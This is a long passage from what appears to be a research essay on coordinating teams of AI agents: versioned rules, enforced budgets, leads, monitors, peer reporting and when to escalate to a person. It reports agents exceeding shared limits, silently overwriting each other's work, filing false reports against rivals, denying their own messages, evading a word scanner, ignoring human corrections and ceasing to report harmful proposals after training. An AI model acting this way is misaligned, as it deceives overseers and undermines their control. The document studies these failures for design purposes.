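A file with one writer can still reach agents in different versions, because some harnesses load it once and keep that copy for the whole session. A version check deals with this at the commit, the moment when a proposed action takes effect. It works as follows:

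1. Every rule has a version number, which goes up by one whenever the owner changes the text.
2. When the harness puts a rule into an agent's context, it records the rule and its version on a list for that agent.
3. When the agent proposes an action, the harness attaches the list.
4. At the commit, the harness compares every version on the list with the current one. If they all match, the action takes effect, and nothing else can commit between the comparison and the action.
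5. If any version differs, the harness refuses the action, shows the agent the new text and updates the list. The agent then proposes an action again.

If L is the list, the harness accepts the action only if

v = current(r) for every (r, v) ∈ L

Suppose the owner decides one morning that invoices should use the customer's time zone after all:

| Time | What happens | Current version | Version on the reports agent's list |
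|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The reports agent starts and loads "store all dates in UTC" | 1 | 1 |
| 9:20 | The owner adds "except invoice dates, which use the customer's time zone" | 2 | 1 |
| 9:30 | The agent tries to save a Sydney customer's invoice in UTC; the harness refuses and supplies the new text | 2 | 2 |
| 9:32 | The agent converts the date to Sydney time and tries again; the harness accepts | 2 | 2 |

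Without the check, the agent would have saved the invoice in UTC at 9:30 and reported, quite sincerely, that it had followed the rule.

The technique, called optimistic concurrency control, dates from 1981. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists several everyday versions of it, including a web request that succeeds only if the page has not changed since the sender last saw it.

Heng states that the check gives the same result as if the agents had taken turns, in the order of their commits, provided that the list contains everything the action depended on, every change raises a version number, and the comparison and the action happen in one step. An action that passes the check relied only on text that is still current, so if the agent had begun its work at that moment, it would have seen the same text and, with the same random draws, proposed the same action.

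The first of those conditions is the difficult one. An agent may rely on something it read five turns ago, or on a teammate's message, and the harness has to track that. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a related gap. In three failed runs, one agent wrote a support ticket twice, while another read the first version and handed the case on. The check never ran because the second agent had written nothing. Similarly, the interface agent could read version 1 of the UTC rule and pass it to the reports agent in a message just before the owner changes it. The reports agent's list would then contain no version of the rule to compare. To close the gap, the harness has to check messages that hand over work as well as changes to files.

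### An experiment with outdated information

Heng tested version checks on simulated telephone support, where a customer controls the phone and a GPT-6 Sol agent controls the account. In some tasks, the researchers' software changed an account detail after the agent read it but before the agent acted.

The harness had either no check, an ordinary check that the action was allowed on the current account, or both that check and a version check. When the change made the action forbidden, both setups with checks prevented every violation, while agents without a check committed violations in 14 of 34 cases. When the action was still allowed but relied on an old figure, the ordinary check alone let it through in 10 of 10 runs, and adding the version check stopped it every time. The agent never reread the figure on its own in those runs.

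The benchmark's grading gave the ordinary check full marks in all ten because it scored only the result. An owner who tests her agents this way could easily miss that they are following old rules. Neither check blocked a correct action in the tasks Heng left unaltered, but there were only seven.

### What version checks cost

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that adds version checks to a team of coding agents sharing one workspace. A manager agent divides the work, and only it can commit the finished code. When one of the other agents tries to edit a file, STORM checks whether any file that agent has read has since changed. If so, STORM refuses the edit and returns the current file with a list of what is out of date. It then briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each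 other's work.

They compared this with other arrangements on 16 programming projects, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to four agents besides the manager:

| Arrangement | Tests passed, averaged over projects | Tests passed, all projects pooled |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| Team with instructions to stay out of each other's way | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| Team with separate copies, merged at the end | 63.8% | 24.6% |
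| Team with version checks | 82.5% | 46.2% |

The second row matters most for shared rules. Telling the agents to keep apart did no better than giving them separate copies. Liu and colleagues report that agents frequently broke those instructions and silently overwrote each other's work. The version checks did not depend on the agents remembering anything.

The check may not explain all of STORM's improvement, because its agents also saw each other's edits immediately and left comments explaining what their code was for, and this comparison does not separate the three. With the other two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM passed more tests than a single agent overall but had a slightly lower average per project. STORM's Sonnet runs also cost more, at $292 compared with about $66 for a single agent, judging by the cost ratios that Liu and colleagues report. The single agent was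 limited to 100 steps, far fewer than the team as a whole, so some of the difference in both cost and results comes from the team doing more work.

When Liu and colleagues raised the maximum number of agents from two to eight, the average result per project rose from 71.3% to 87.1%, and the cost rose from $199 to $429. In CooperBench, by contrast, adding agents had made results much worse.

After a refusal, an ordinary database can repeat the failed operation in a fraction of a second, but an agent may have to redo work that took several minutes and many thousands of tokens. Many refusals will also be unnecessary. For example, after the owner's change at 9:20, an agent that is only trying to save an employee's start date in UTC still has version 1 on its list, so the harness refuses the action even though both versions allow it.

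*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* separates three conditions that a harness could test at the commit:

- **Has anything changed?** This is simple and safe, but a corrected spelling mistake anywhere in the rule file stops every agent.
- **Has anything this agent read changed?** This is the check in the algorithm above. It stops fewer agents, but still refuses the employee's start date.
- **Is the action still valid?** This would let the start date through, but somebody has to write the rule as a program.

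The third is the most precise but the least available. A practical compromise for the repository would be to check the date rule with a program and use version numbers for everything else.

Teams can also waste less work. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system that repairs the affected part of an agent's work instead of making the agent start again or wait. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* recommends locking an item before an agent reads it when redoing model work would be worse than losing the collaboration of the agents locked out. An agent that can't get the lock drops the task before doing the model work. Locking a rule file this way could be awkward, because if the owner needs the same lock to edit the file, a long-running agent would keep her from correcting a mistake in the rule it was following.

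### Limits that belong to the whole team

Version checks don't protect a rule such as "the team may run at most 20 commands". Suppose 10 commands are left and two agents each plan to run 6. Each plan fits within the limit when it is made, but together they exceed it. Heng proposes giving every such limit an owner that can see the total and refuse anything that would exceed the limit.

To test this, Heng used a task from TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier work together with a shared limit of 20 command runs. All three agents ran on GPT-6 Sol:

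| How the team's limit worked | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 |
| The agents could see the running total | 4 of 5 |
| The harness refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 |

Showing agents the total reduced the median number of commands from 70 to 29. That is still 9 over the limit of 20, too many to explain by two agents' plans colliding, so agents probably continued after the display showed that nothing was left. When the harness enforced the limit, every run stopped at exactly 20 commands, and the harness rejected between 1 and 32 further attempts. The teams made about as much progress on the task as before (0.874 on average, against 0.860).

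The quotas solve the problem without a central count. If agent i may use at most Bᵢ, and

B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₘ = B

then no combination of permitted actions can exceed B. The price is that the executor can't borrow from a verifier that has finished early. In Heng's runs this did no visible harm, since the teams with quotas scored 0.960 for progress. That score isn't quite comparable with the 0.874, because the earlier teams also had to pass a check on the verifier's sign-off. With five runs per arrangement, the study shows convincingly that enforcement works but says little about which form of it is better.

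An earlier attempt failed because Heng's harness limited a count that the task kept internally, while the grading was based on the number of commands run. The guard worked as designed, but teams still ran between 22 and 67 commands. An owner can make the same mistake if, for example, she limits the number of schema changes when her concern is how long the database is unavailable.

Shared resources without an owner can fail much more dramatically. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity, and the agents had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

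### Rechecking finished work

An action that follows the current rules can still be undone. The interface agent might convert the old invoices to UTC and report the job done, and then a forgotten script might restore the Sydney dates overnight. The agent would have no reason to look again, because every check passed at the commit.

Heng tested this case in the telephone-support study by silently undoing a change that the agent had already made. Agents scored 0.00 on these tasks without any check and 0.07 with the ordinary check, because they believed the work was finished. In the third arrangement, the harness kept checking whether the change still held and sent the agent one notice when it did not. The score rose to 1.00, and the agent redid the work in all 15 runs, though nothing in the design forced it to. Heng notes that any program that compares the actual state with the intended one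 and reports a difference should work equally well. Because Heng planted these failures, the study can't show how often finished work is undone in practice.

Making the repair automatic is risky, since automatic repairs helped escalate the sabotage in Anthropic's migration experiment. A recheck works well when the intended state is settled, as it was in Heng's tasks. But if two agents have incompatible instructions, each one's recheck will report the other's work as a fault. The notice should therefore include who made the later change and under which version of the rule, so that an agent can tell whether the change was accidental or deliberate.

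### Leads and priorities for a shared budget

An owner can put an agent in charge instead of relying on a harness. In Paliskara and colleagues' study of agents that serve different users, each user still had an agent, and the team lead was an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some teams, only the lead could change the jobs that drew on the overnight token budget. In others, the lead could only advise.

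Both kinds helped. Adding a lead raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best achievable value. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with four or eight users did better than a coordinator. Teams with sixteen users did not reliably do so, but they still did better with a lead than without one. The difficulty may be the number of conversations, since a lead has to ask each user's agent or check the list of jobs to learn what that user wants, but the study did not test this.

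The comparison with the coordinator is also a little unfair. Every lead had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator had instructions to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done just as well. Because of service failures, the researchers also had to discard many runs, including more than half of the four-user runs for some leads on Sonnet 5.

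### A stated order at the merge queue

The merge queue separates the effect of a lead from the effect of a clear priority. In its hardest scenario, four proposed changes competed for one machine that ran the tests, and there was time to merge only three. The figures are percentages of the best achievable release value:

| Arrangement in the hardest scenario | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
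| Team without a lead | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the release manager's order | 97% | 67% |
| The same, with an instruction that the last change in the order stands down | 83% | 95% |
| Team and lead that know the order | 45% | 67% |
| The same, and the lead drops the last change in its first message | 95% | 96% |

Adding a lead without guidance worsened results for both models. Opus 5 needed to be told only the order, while Sonnet 5 also needed to be told that the last change was out. Averaged over all three scenarios, the arrangement in the bottom row reached 97% with both models, higher than the coordinator, which did not have the order. The arrangements with a stated order had only four or five runs per scenario, so the differences between them are uncertain.

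Still, the pattern makes sense, because each agent can interpret "Land the most valuable changes" in favour of its own user. "First 201, then 202, then 203, and 204 is out" leaves much less to interpret. However, someone with authority has to make that decision, and the owner of change 204 has to accept that it is excluded.

Paliskara and colleagues also tried giving the agents a written charter, with instructions to treat the four changes as one release and settle the order among themselves. The charter raised Opus 5's score in the hardest scenario to 81% but Sonnet 5's only to 58%, which suggests that agents can agree to set priorities without actually setting them.

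### More exact instructions at the clinic

At the clinic, all the agents had the same written procedure from the start, including permission to move a routine appointment for a sicker patient, but they often failed to act on it. Paliskara and colleagues therefore added three instructions. An agent could not turn an urgent patient away with advice or a later date unless a clinician had said the patient did not need to be seen that day. It had to act on information about a patient even if a relative provided it. It also had to make the booking before doing anything else.

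With the new instructions, teams running on Opus 5 succeeded in 95.3% of cases, up from 70.5%, and teams on Sonnet 5 in 91.8%, up from 65.3%. Both did better than the coordinators, which did not have the new instructions. The ban on turning patients away probably made the difference for Opus 5, because all three sets of instructions that the researchers tried contained it and its teams scored within two points of each other on all three. Sonnet 5 also needed the instruction to be more alert to information from relatives. Its teams scored 82.9% when a different instruction replaced that one.

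This remedy suits a clinic, where an urgent patient clearly comes before a routine check-up. An equally firm instruction in the repository, such as "never close a request without making the change", would probably cause more schema conflicts than it prevented.

### Reading messages before acting

The personal assistants had a different problem. An agent often placed the group's order before another user's request had reached its context. Paliskara and colleagues took runs in which the team had failed to respect the request and repeated them with various remedies:

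| Remedy in the repeated run | Opus 5 respected the request | Sonnet 5 respected the request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each item and approval by each user's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

The first row is a baseline, since some runs fail by chance and would succeed on a second try. Giving a lead sole control of the order did no better than that baseline. A lead that hasn't read its messages can leave out a request as easily as any other agent. Forcing the agent to read its messages recovered many more of the failed runs. This works much like a version check, because the harness makes sure the agent has seen the latest information before it commits.

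House rules in an AGENTS.md file had a weaker effect than coordinators. In fresh runs, the rules raised the share of respected requests from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, compared with 88% and 75% for coordinators. One rule required an agent to get a message from another user's agent before touching that user's items, but more than 90% of edits to other users' items still came before any message.

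### Teams that avoided conflict by working apart

Anthropic's experiments with larger teams give less reason to rely on a chain of command. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a repository. One set of instructions only required the agents to form teams. Another specified which teams to form, such as programmers, artists and testers. A third made one agent chief executive and required the others to take assignments from it.

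The choice made little difference, and all the games were bad. This fits the merge-queue result, where a lead without guidance did harm. Giving an agent a title does not tell it anything more about what the users want or enable it to stop a bad change. The result from the games is weaker evidence about leads like those in the token-budget study, which had a clear measure of success and few decisions to make.

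Results varied much more between models than between instructions. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by staying out of each other's files. Anthropic measured this by how much of each file other agents had written, giving more weight to the files an agent had contributed to most. The typical agent on these two models had written nearly all of the content in the files it worked on. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files considerably and merged most of their changes.

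A low number of conflicts can therefore be misleading. If the reports agent keeps its own date functions and never opens any other agent's, it will not conflict with the interface agent, but the customer will see one date on the web page and another in the report. Dividing the files among agents gives each file a clear owner, but the rules for how the files fit together also need an owner.

### Consistent but wrong

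All these measures keep agents to the recorded rules, but the record can be wrong. In Heng's example, every agent on a team has a budget of $10,000 on record, but an instruction that nobody entered has cut it to $5,000. The agents agree with each other and pass every check, yet they overspend. Similarly, if the owner of the repository approves Sydney time in a chat and forgets to update the file, version 1 stays current and the harness will keep every agent on a rule that she has abandoned.

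Agents may also lack the information they need to apply an up-to-date rule. The new invoice rule depends on where the customer is, which nobody needed to know while all dates were in UTC. The harness can detect from a version number that the rule has changed, but not that the agents now need the customer's address. Heng simulated, without language models, 200 purchasing projects in which new rules kept making new facts relevant. Software that kept applying the original rules approved 3,961 invalid actions. Software that had the new rules but only the old information approved no invalid actions but blocked 2,618 valid ones. Software that worked out which facts the new rules required after each change made neither error, and used 28% of the resources needed to share every available fact.

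A single source also spreads its mistakes to every agent. If the owner types the wrong time zone into the file, all the agents will use it, whereas an agent that misremembers the rule spoils only its own work. Since agents on the same model tend to make the same choices, it is also less likely that one of them will do something different and reveal the error.

Finally, the owner can become a bottleneck. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and random review times, an owner who can review μ proposals an hour and receives λ of them takes on average

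1/(μ − λ)

hours to deal with each one, including the wait. With a capacity of 10 an hour, 8 proposals an hour mean half an hour each, and 9.5 mean two hours. In the meantime, agents have to wait, or work under a rule that they have good reason to think needs changing. The pressure is lower if rules change rarely, because any number of agents can read the file at once. The owner can also hand over parts of it, for example by letting the release agent decide what counts as a schema change. There are then two writers, but each line still has only one.

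All of this assumes that someone can act as the owner of the rules. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can set the rules for all of them. When several organisations share a platform, they first have to agree on common rules, and none of them can change those rules alone. Agents that meet on the open internet have no central authority, so a company can maintain its own rule file perfectly and still not know which rules the other agents are following.

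## Enforcing rules, objecting to them and asking a person

An agent can load the current rule, understand it and still break it, as most of Vaid's agents did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Something therefore has to notice violations and respond to them, whether that is the harness, an agent whose only job is to monitor the others, or the other agents themselves.

### Who can enforce a rule

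When a program can check a rule, the harness is the most dependable way to enforce it, though the check covers only what its programmer thought of. Heng's teams reliably kept to their command limit only when the harness enforced it.

AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) describes a nine-day game in the AI Village. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the AI Digest summary, which AI Digest warns may contain errors.) The agents built a role-playing game together, and each morning a secret dice roll made some of them saboteurs, who had to sneak references to eggs into the code. The other agents wrote a scanner for more than 45 banned words and required two reviewers for each change. Two eggs still got through in roughly 300 changes. One was a phoenix, which was not yet on the list, and the other was an egg shape drawn with only numbers. In the same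 way, a program can reject an invoice date without a UTC marker, but it can't catch a Sydney time that an agent has wrongly marked as UTC.

A check that makes violations impossible can also hide a bad rule. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that disobedience may be a sign that rules no longer serve their purpose, and they warn against replacing norms with hard constraints just because software makes it easy. An owner can keep some of the evidence that a rule is failing by having the harness log every action it blocks.

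A monitoring agent can judge whether other agents have followed rules that nobody can write as a program. Anderson recommends a monitor from a different model family, because copies of one model tend to fail together. But a monitor that watches each agent separately can still miss a harmful task that several agents have split into harmless-looking pieces. The monitor is also an agent, so somebody has to check that it follows its own rules, much as Chassang's farms needed rules about their partners' rules.

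Peers already read each other's work, but an agent that stops to check a colleague gets less of its own work done. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues designed a system for conventional software agents that uses the fees it charges for its services to pay for this checking. They show that in some cases no agent breaks a rule in equilibrium. That result depends on agents responding to incentives as the theory assumes, which language-model agents often fail to do.

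### Agents that report their competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let language-model agents report each other in three simulated environments:

- Marketing agents compete for users' votes on their posts, under a ban on deceptive claims adapted from Meta's advertising standards.
- Chatbot services compete in pairs to give the answer users prefer, under policies adapted from OpenAI's.
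- Fishing companies share a lake, under guidelines adapted from a United Nations code that requires sustainable practices and honest reporting.

Each simulation lasted 15 rounds. Half the agents were good, meaning the researchers had set them up to follow the rules, and half were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a Qwen model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. They gave others prompts that ranged from an order to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon.

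Under the simplest scheme, any report removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. The fine-tuned agents used this to get rid of competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot environments, reports removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Only the bad agents wrote in their reasoning about eliminating competitors.

In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because an agent that overfishes takes fish from everyone, whereas a marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not. Agents ordered to win at all costs filed false reports even in the fishery, and those reports destroyed it within three rounds.

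### Making false reports expensive

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four schemes that check reports before acting on them. In Checked, a small language model examines every report and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation. An agent that files a false report loses nothing and can try again in the next round. Backfire removes the reporter if the model rejects the report, so it also removes honest agents that make a mistake.

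The other two schemes give each agent a reputation. In RepVote, an agent with v valid reports and f false ones has the reputation

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

so a new agent starts at 2/3. The model checks a target only when the reputations behind the reports against it add up to at least 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough, but an agent that has filed a false report needs support or has to report again. The flaw is that an agent can protect its reputation by mixing false reports with valid ones.

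EscRepVote makes each false report cost more than the last:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, the reputation of an agent that files only false reports falls to 1/3 after the first, 1/6 after the second and 2/21 after the third. The agent would then have to file seven more reports to trigger a check. An agent with ten valid and ten false reports has a reputation of 0.52 in RepVote but 0.07 here.

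The table shows how well each scheme removed bad agents without removing good ones. A score of 1 means the scheme did no better than removing agents at random.

| Scheme | Marketing, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse reports | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Fishing, fine-tuned | Fishing, told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
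| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, and in eight of them it needed less checking than Checked. Backfire came first in five, all with agents whose prompts hinted at or ordered the abuse of reports, but it did worse than chance with fine-tuned chatbots. EscRepVote therefore looks like the safest choice for an owner who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect.

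I would hesitate to use this reputation formula unchanged in a team that runs for months, because mistakes lower an agent's reputation permanently. With k = 3, an honest agent that is wrong in one report out of ten has a reputation of 0.73 after ten reports, 0.51 after fifty and 0.36 after a hundred, so eventually it can no longer trigger a check with one report. Fifteen rounds are too few to show this problem. Letting old mistakes expire might solve it, but would also help a patient abuser.

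These environments also reward agents for removing each other, which gives them a reason to file false reports. Three coding agents with one owner have much less reason to do so, unless their users have given them incompatible instructions.

### Peer punishment

Agents can also punish each other directly. In Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, villagers share a lake and can pay to punish one another. If a villager catches h and eats c, its wealth changes each round by

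h − c − γB − βV

where B is 1 if it punished somebody and V is 1 if somebody punished it. The researchers first ran the game with simple programs as villagers. Cooperation collapsed soon after they switched punishment off, but they did not repeat that test with language models.

With language models, they tested the effect of a shared norm instead. Each round, villagers could propose a norm in words and vote on the proposals, and they could see how their neighbours were doing and imitate the successful ones. Groups with neither option lasted 16.2 rounds on average before the fish ran out or somebody starved. Groups that could only imitate lasted 17.6 rounds, and groups that could only vote on a norm lasted 27.1. GPT-4o groups lasted just 16.7 rounds with the norm, so it didn't help every model. These results support having one stated rule, but they give little evidence about whether punishment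 makes agents keep it.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on punishment. They trained a mid-sized model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, rewarding the group as a whole, and tested it at intervals during training. One test was a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pool. Without punishment, average contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and recovered only to about half. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. The threat of punishment apparently kept agents cooperating even when training had made them less willing to do so without it.

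However, agents may avoid enforcement if they can. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), players choose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without them. According to *PAVE* (2026), reasoning models consistently chose the group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the one with sanctions and cooperated. The owner of a repository can avoid this by making enforcement mandatory.

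Agents can also punish an innocent peer without meaning harm. Kozobarich reports that during the saboteur game, DeepSeek mistook the spacing in GPT-5's badly indented code for a coded egg message, and the Village voted GPT-5 out for the day. Under the game's rules, the agents had only five minutes to discuss an accusation and vote.

### When the rule itself is wrong

Better enforcement makes a bad rule more harmful. Suppose the reports agent issues an invoice in Sydney at 9 a.m. on 1 July, the first day of the Australian financial year. In UTC it is still 11 p.m. on 30 June, so the rule puts the invoice in the wrong financial year. If the agent follows the rule without objecting, the accounts will be wrong. If it uses Sydney time without telling anyone, the next agent will find an unexplained violation and may copy it.

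Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish four kinds of deliberate disobedience, each of which calls for a different response:

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds to save time | Punish it |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical help | Waive the punishment |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned health images to get the ban changed | Punish it, but record it as a reason to review the rule |
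| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its owner can afford the fines | Punish it, and ignore it when reviewing the rule |

This is a conceptual scheme, which the researchers have not tested, and it relies on agents giving honest reasons. Agents should also seldom need civil disobedience. Activists break a rule in public partly because the people in charge have not listened, whereas an agent can simply write to the owner. A reasonable procedure for the repository would be:

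1. The agent reports the problem to the owner, with the text of the rule, its version number and the case that causes trouble.
2. Until the owner replies, the agent follows the current rule if the result is easy to correct later. Otherwise, it pauses that one action and continues with other work.
3. The owner decides, and records the decision in the rule file even if the rule stays the same.

An agent may occasionally be unable to wait. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a robot guide dog whose user tells it to cross on a green light just as a car runs the red light. The robot should disobey at once. In a real emergency, a coding agent could likewise make a single exception and report it immediately, but it should not change the rule's text.

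### Whether agents report problems

The first step depends on agents telling somebody outside the group, since groups often ignore a lone objection. Some agents reliably tell an outsider, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments.

Training can weaken the habit. Zarov and colleagues put their model in three scenarios where agents could do something harmful, refuse, or also report the problem to people. They ran each scenario 30 times at each of ten points in training:

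| Scenario | Measure | Step 50 | Lowest later level | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | Runs with a report to an independent inspector | 100% | 7% or less from step 100 | 7% or less |
| Other agents propose a cyberattack to pass a test | Runs with a report to the evaluation team | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| A company wants engineers to sign a false safety report | Engineers who report it to the regulator | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |

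At every stage, almost all the agents refused to take the harmful action. No agent took control from the committee or joined the attack, and at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign. In the cyberattack scenario, agents still considered reporting in nearly every run until late in training, long after they had stopped doing it. A low rate of violations therefore doesn't show that agents will tell anyone about a problem.

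Zarov and colleagues suggest that the model stopped reporting because its training never rewarded it for doing so, though they did not test this. Their results come from one model and one training method. But Anderson also knows of no evidence that any of OpenAI's agents tried to report or stop the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been less likely than other agents to object.

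An owner can make reporting part of the task, as Vaid did with the ABORT instruction, but the owner should still ask for evidence that can be checked. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Digest, which runs the Village, describes many self-serving falsehoods from the Village's agents. Across 16 models, though, it never caught an agent planning a lie in its reasoning and then telling it.

### How certain an agent should be before acting alone

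If agents asked about every doubtful case, they would save nobody any work. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give a formula for when to ask. Suppose that asking costs c_l, a wrong action costs c_w, and the agent has a probability p of being right. Acting alone then has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, so the agent should ask if

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If a question takes the owner five minutes and a wrong invoice takes her an hour to fix, the agent should ask unless it is about 92% sure it is right. The threshold is higher when agents copy each other. If the other agents would repeat the mistake on ten invoices before anyone noticed, fixing it would take ten hours and the threshold would be above 99%.

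DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and moderating comments. GPT-5-mini behaved as if its threshold for deciding without asking a person were a 53% chance of being right, while several other models asked in most cases even when they were 90% likely to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The models overestimated their accuracy in about two thirds of the conditions.

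Telling a model how serious mistakes would be helped most when it could also reason at length. With both, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking a person 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. An owner could therefore state in the rule file how serious mistakes would be. The study used single agents that could ask only about their own decisions. Teams may behave differently, for example because each agent assumes that another has already asked.

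### What waiting costs

An owner who checks her messages every eight hours will take four hours on average to see a question, which is as long as an entire run of Anthropic's migration experiment. An agent that stops all work for that long loses much of its advantage over a person, so it should pause only the disputed action. For the same reason, several agents with the same objection should add to one report instead of each sending their own.

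In many of the truces in the migration runs, the agents asked for a person to step in only after sabotaging each other. If each agent had asked when it first found another agent's backend on the server, its user would have lost a few hours but could still have chosen the language.

### When agents overrule a person

The last step of the procedure assumes that agents will accept the owner's decision. Kozobarich writes that agents in the Village usually accept corrections from people, but may not if a correction contradicts their shared records. When the organisers told them that the document they had spent a day looking for didn't exist, the agents called this gaslighting. They took the logs of their search as evidence that the document was real. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village that praised them because they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements."

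In the saboteur game, a technical failure led the agents to vote out Claude Code. The next day, an administrator explained that the failure had been genuine. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand. Exclusions lasted only until the end of the day, so there may have been little left to reverse. However, one agent's memory file still recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues," so that agent would read the accusation in later sessions even though a person had already corrected it.

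Records that agents stop believing don't settle such disputes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once accidentally revealed in the group chat that it was a saboteur, then denied saying so. Another agent produced the message with its timestamp, but Sonnet kept denying it, and the agent that had first noticed the message apologised for spreading unverified information.

Anderson cites work showing that agents that accept correction individually may not accept it as a group. The Village cases suggest this could happen when each agent treats the others' agreement as evidence, because a single message from a person then has to outweigh the whole group's agreement.

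The impostors in Shapira and colleagues' study showed that agents shouldn't automatically believe anyone who claims to be in charge. The owner's decision will be easier to trust if it comes through a channel that only she controls. If she changes the rule file herself, version checks can hold every agent to the new text, whether or not they agree with her. She also has to correct their memory files, or an agent may keep treating her decision as a mistake.
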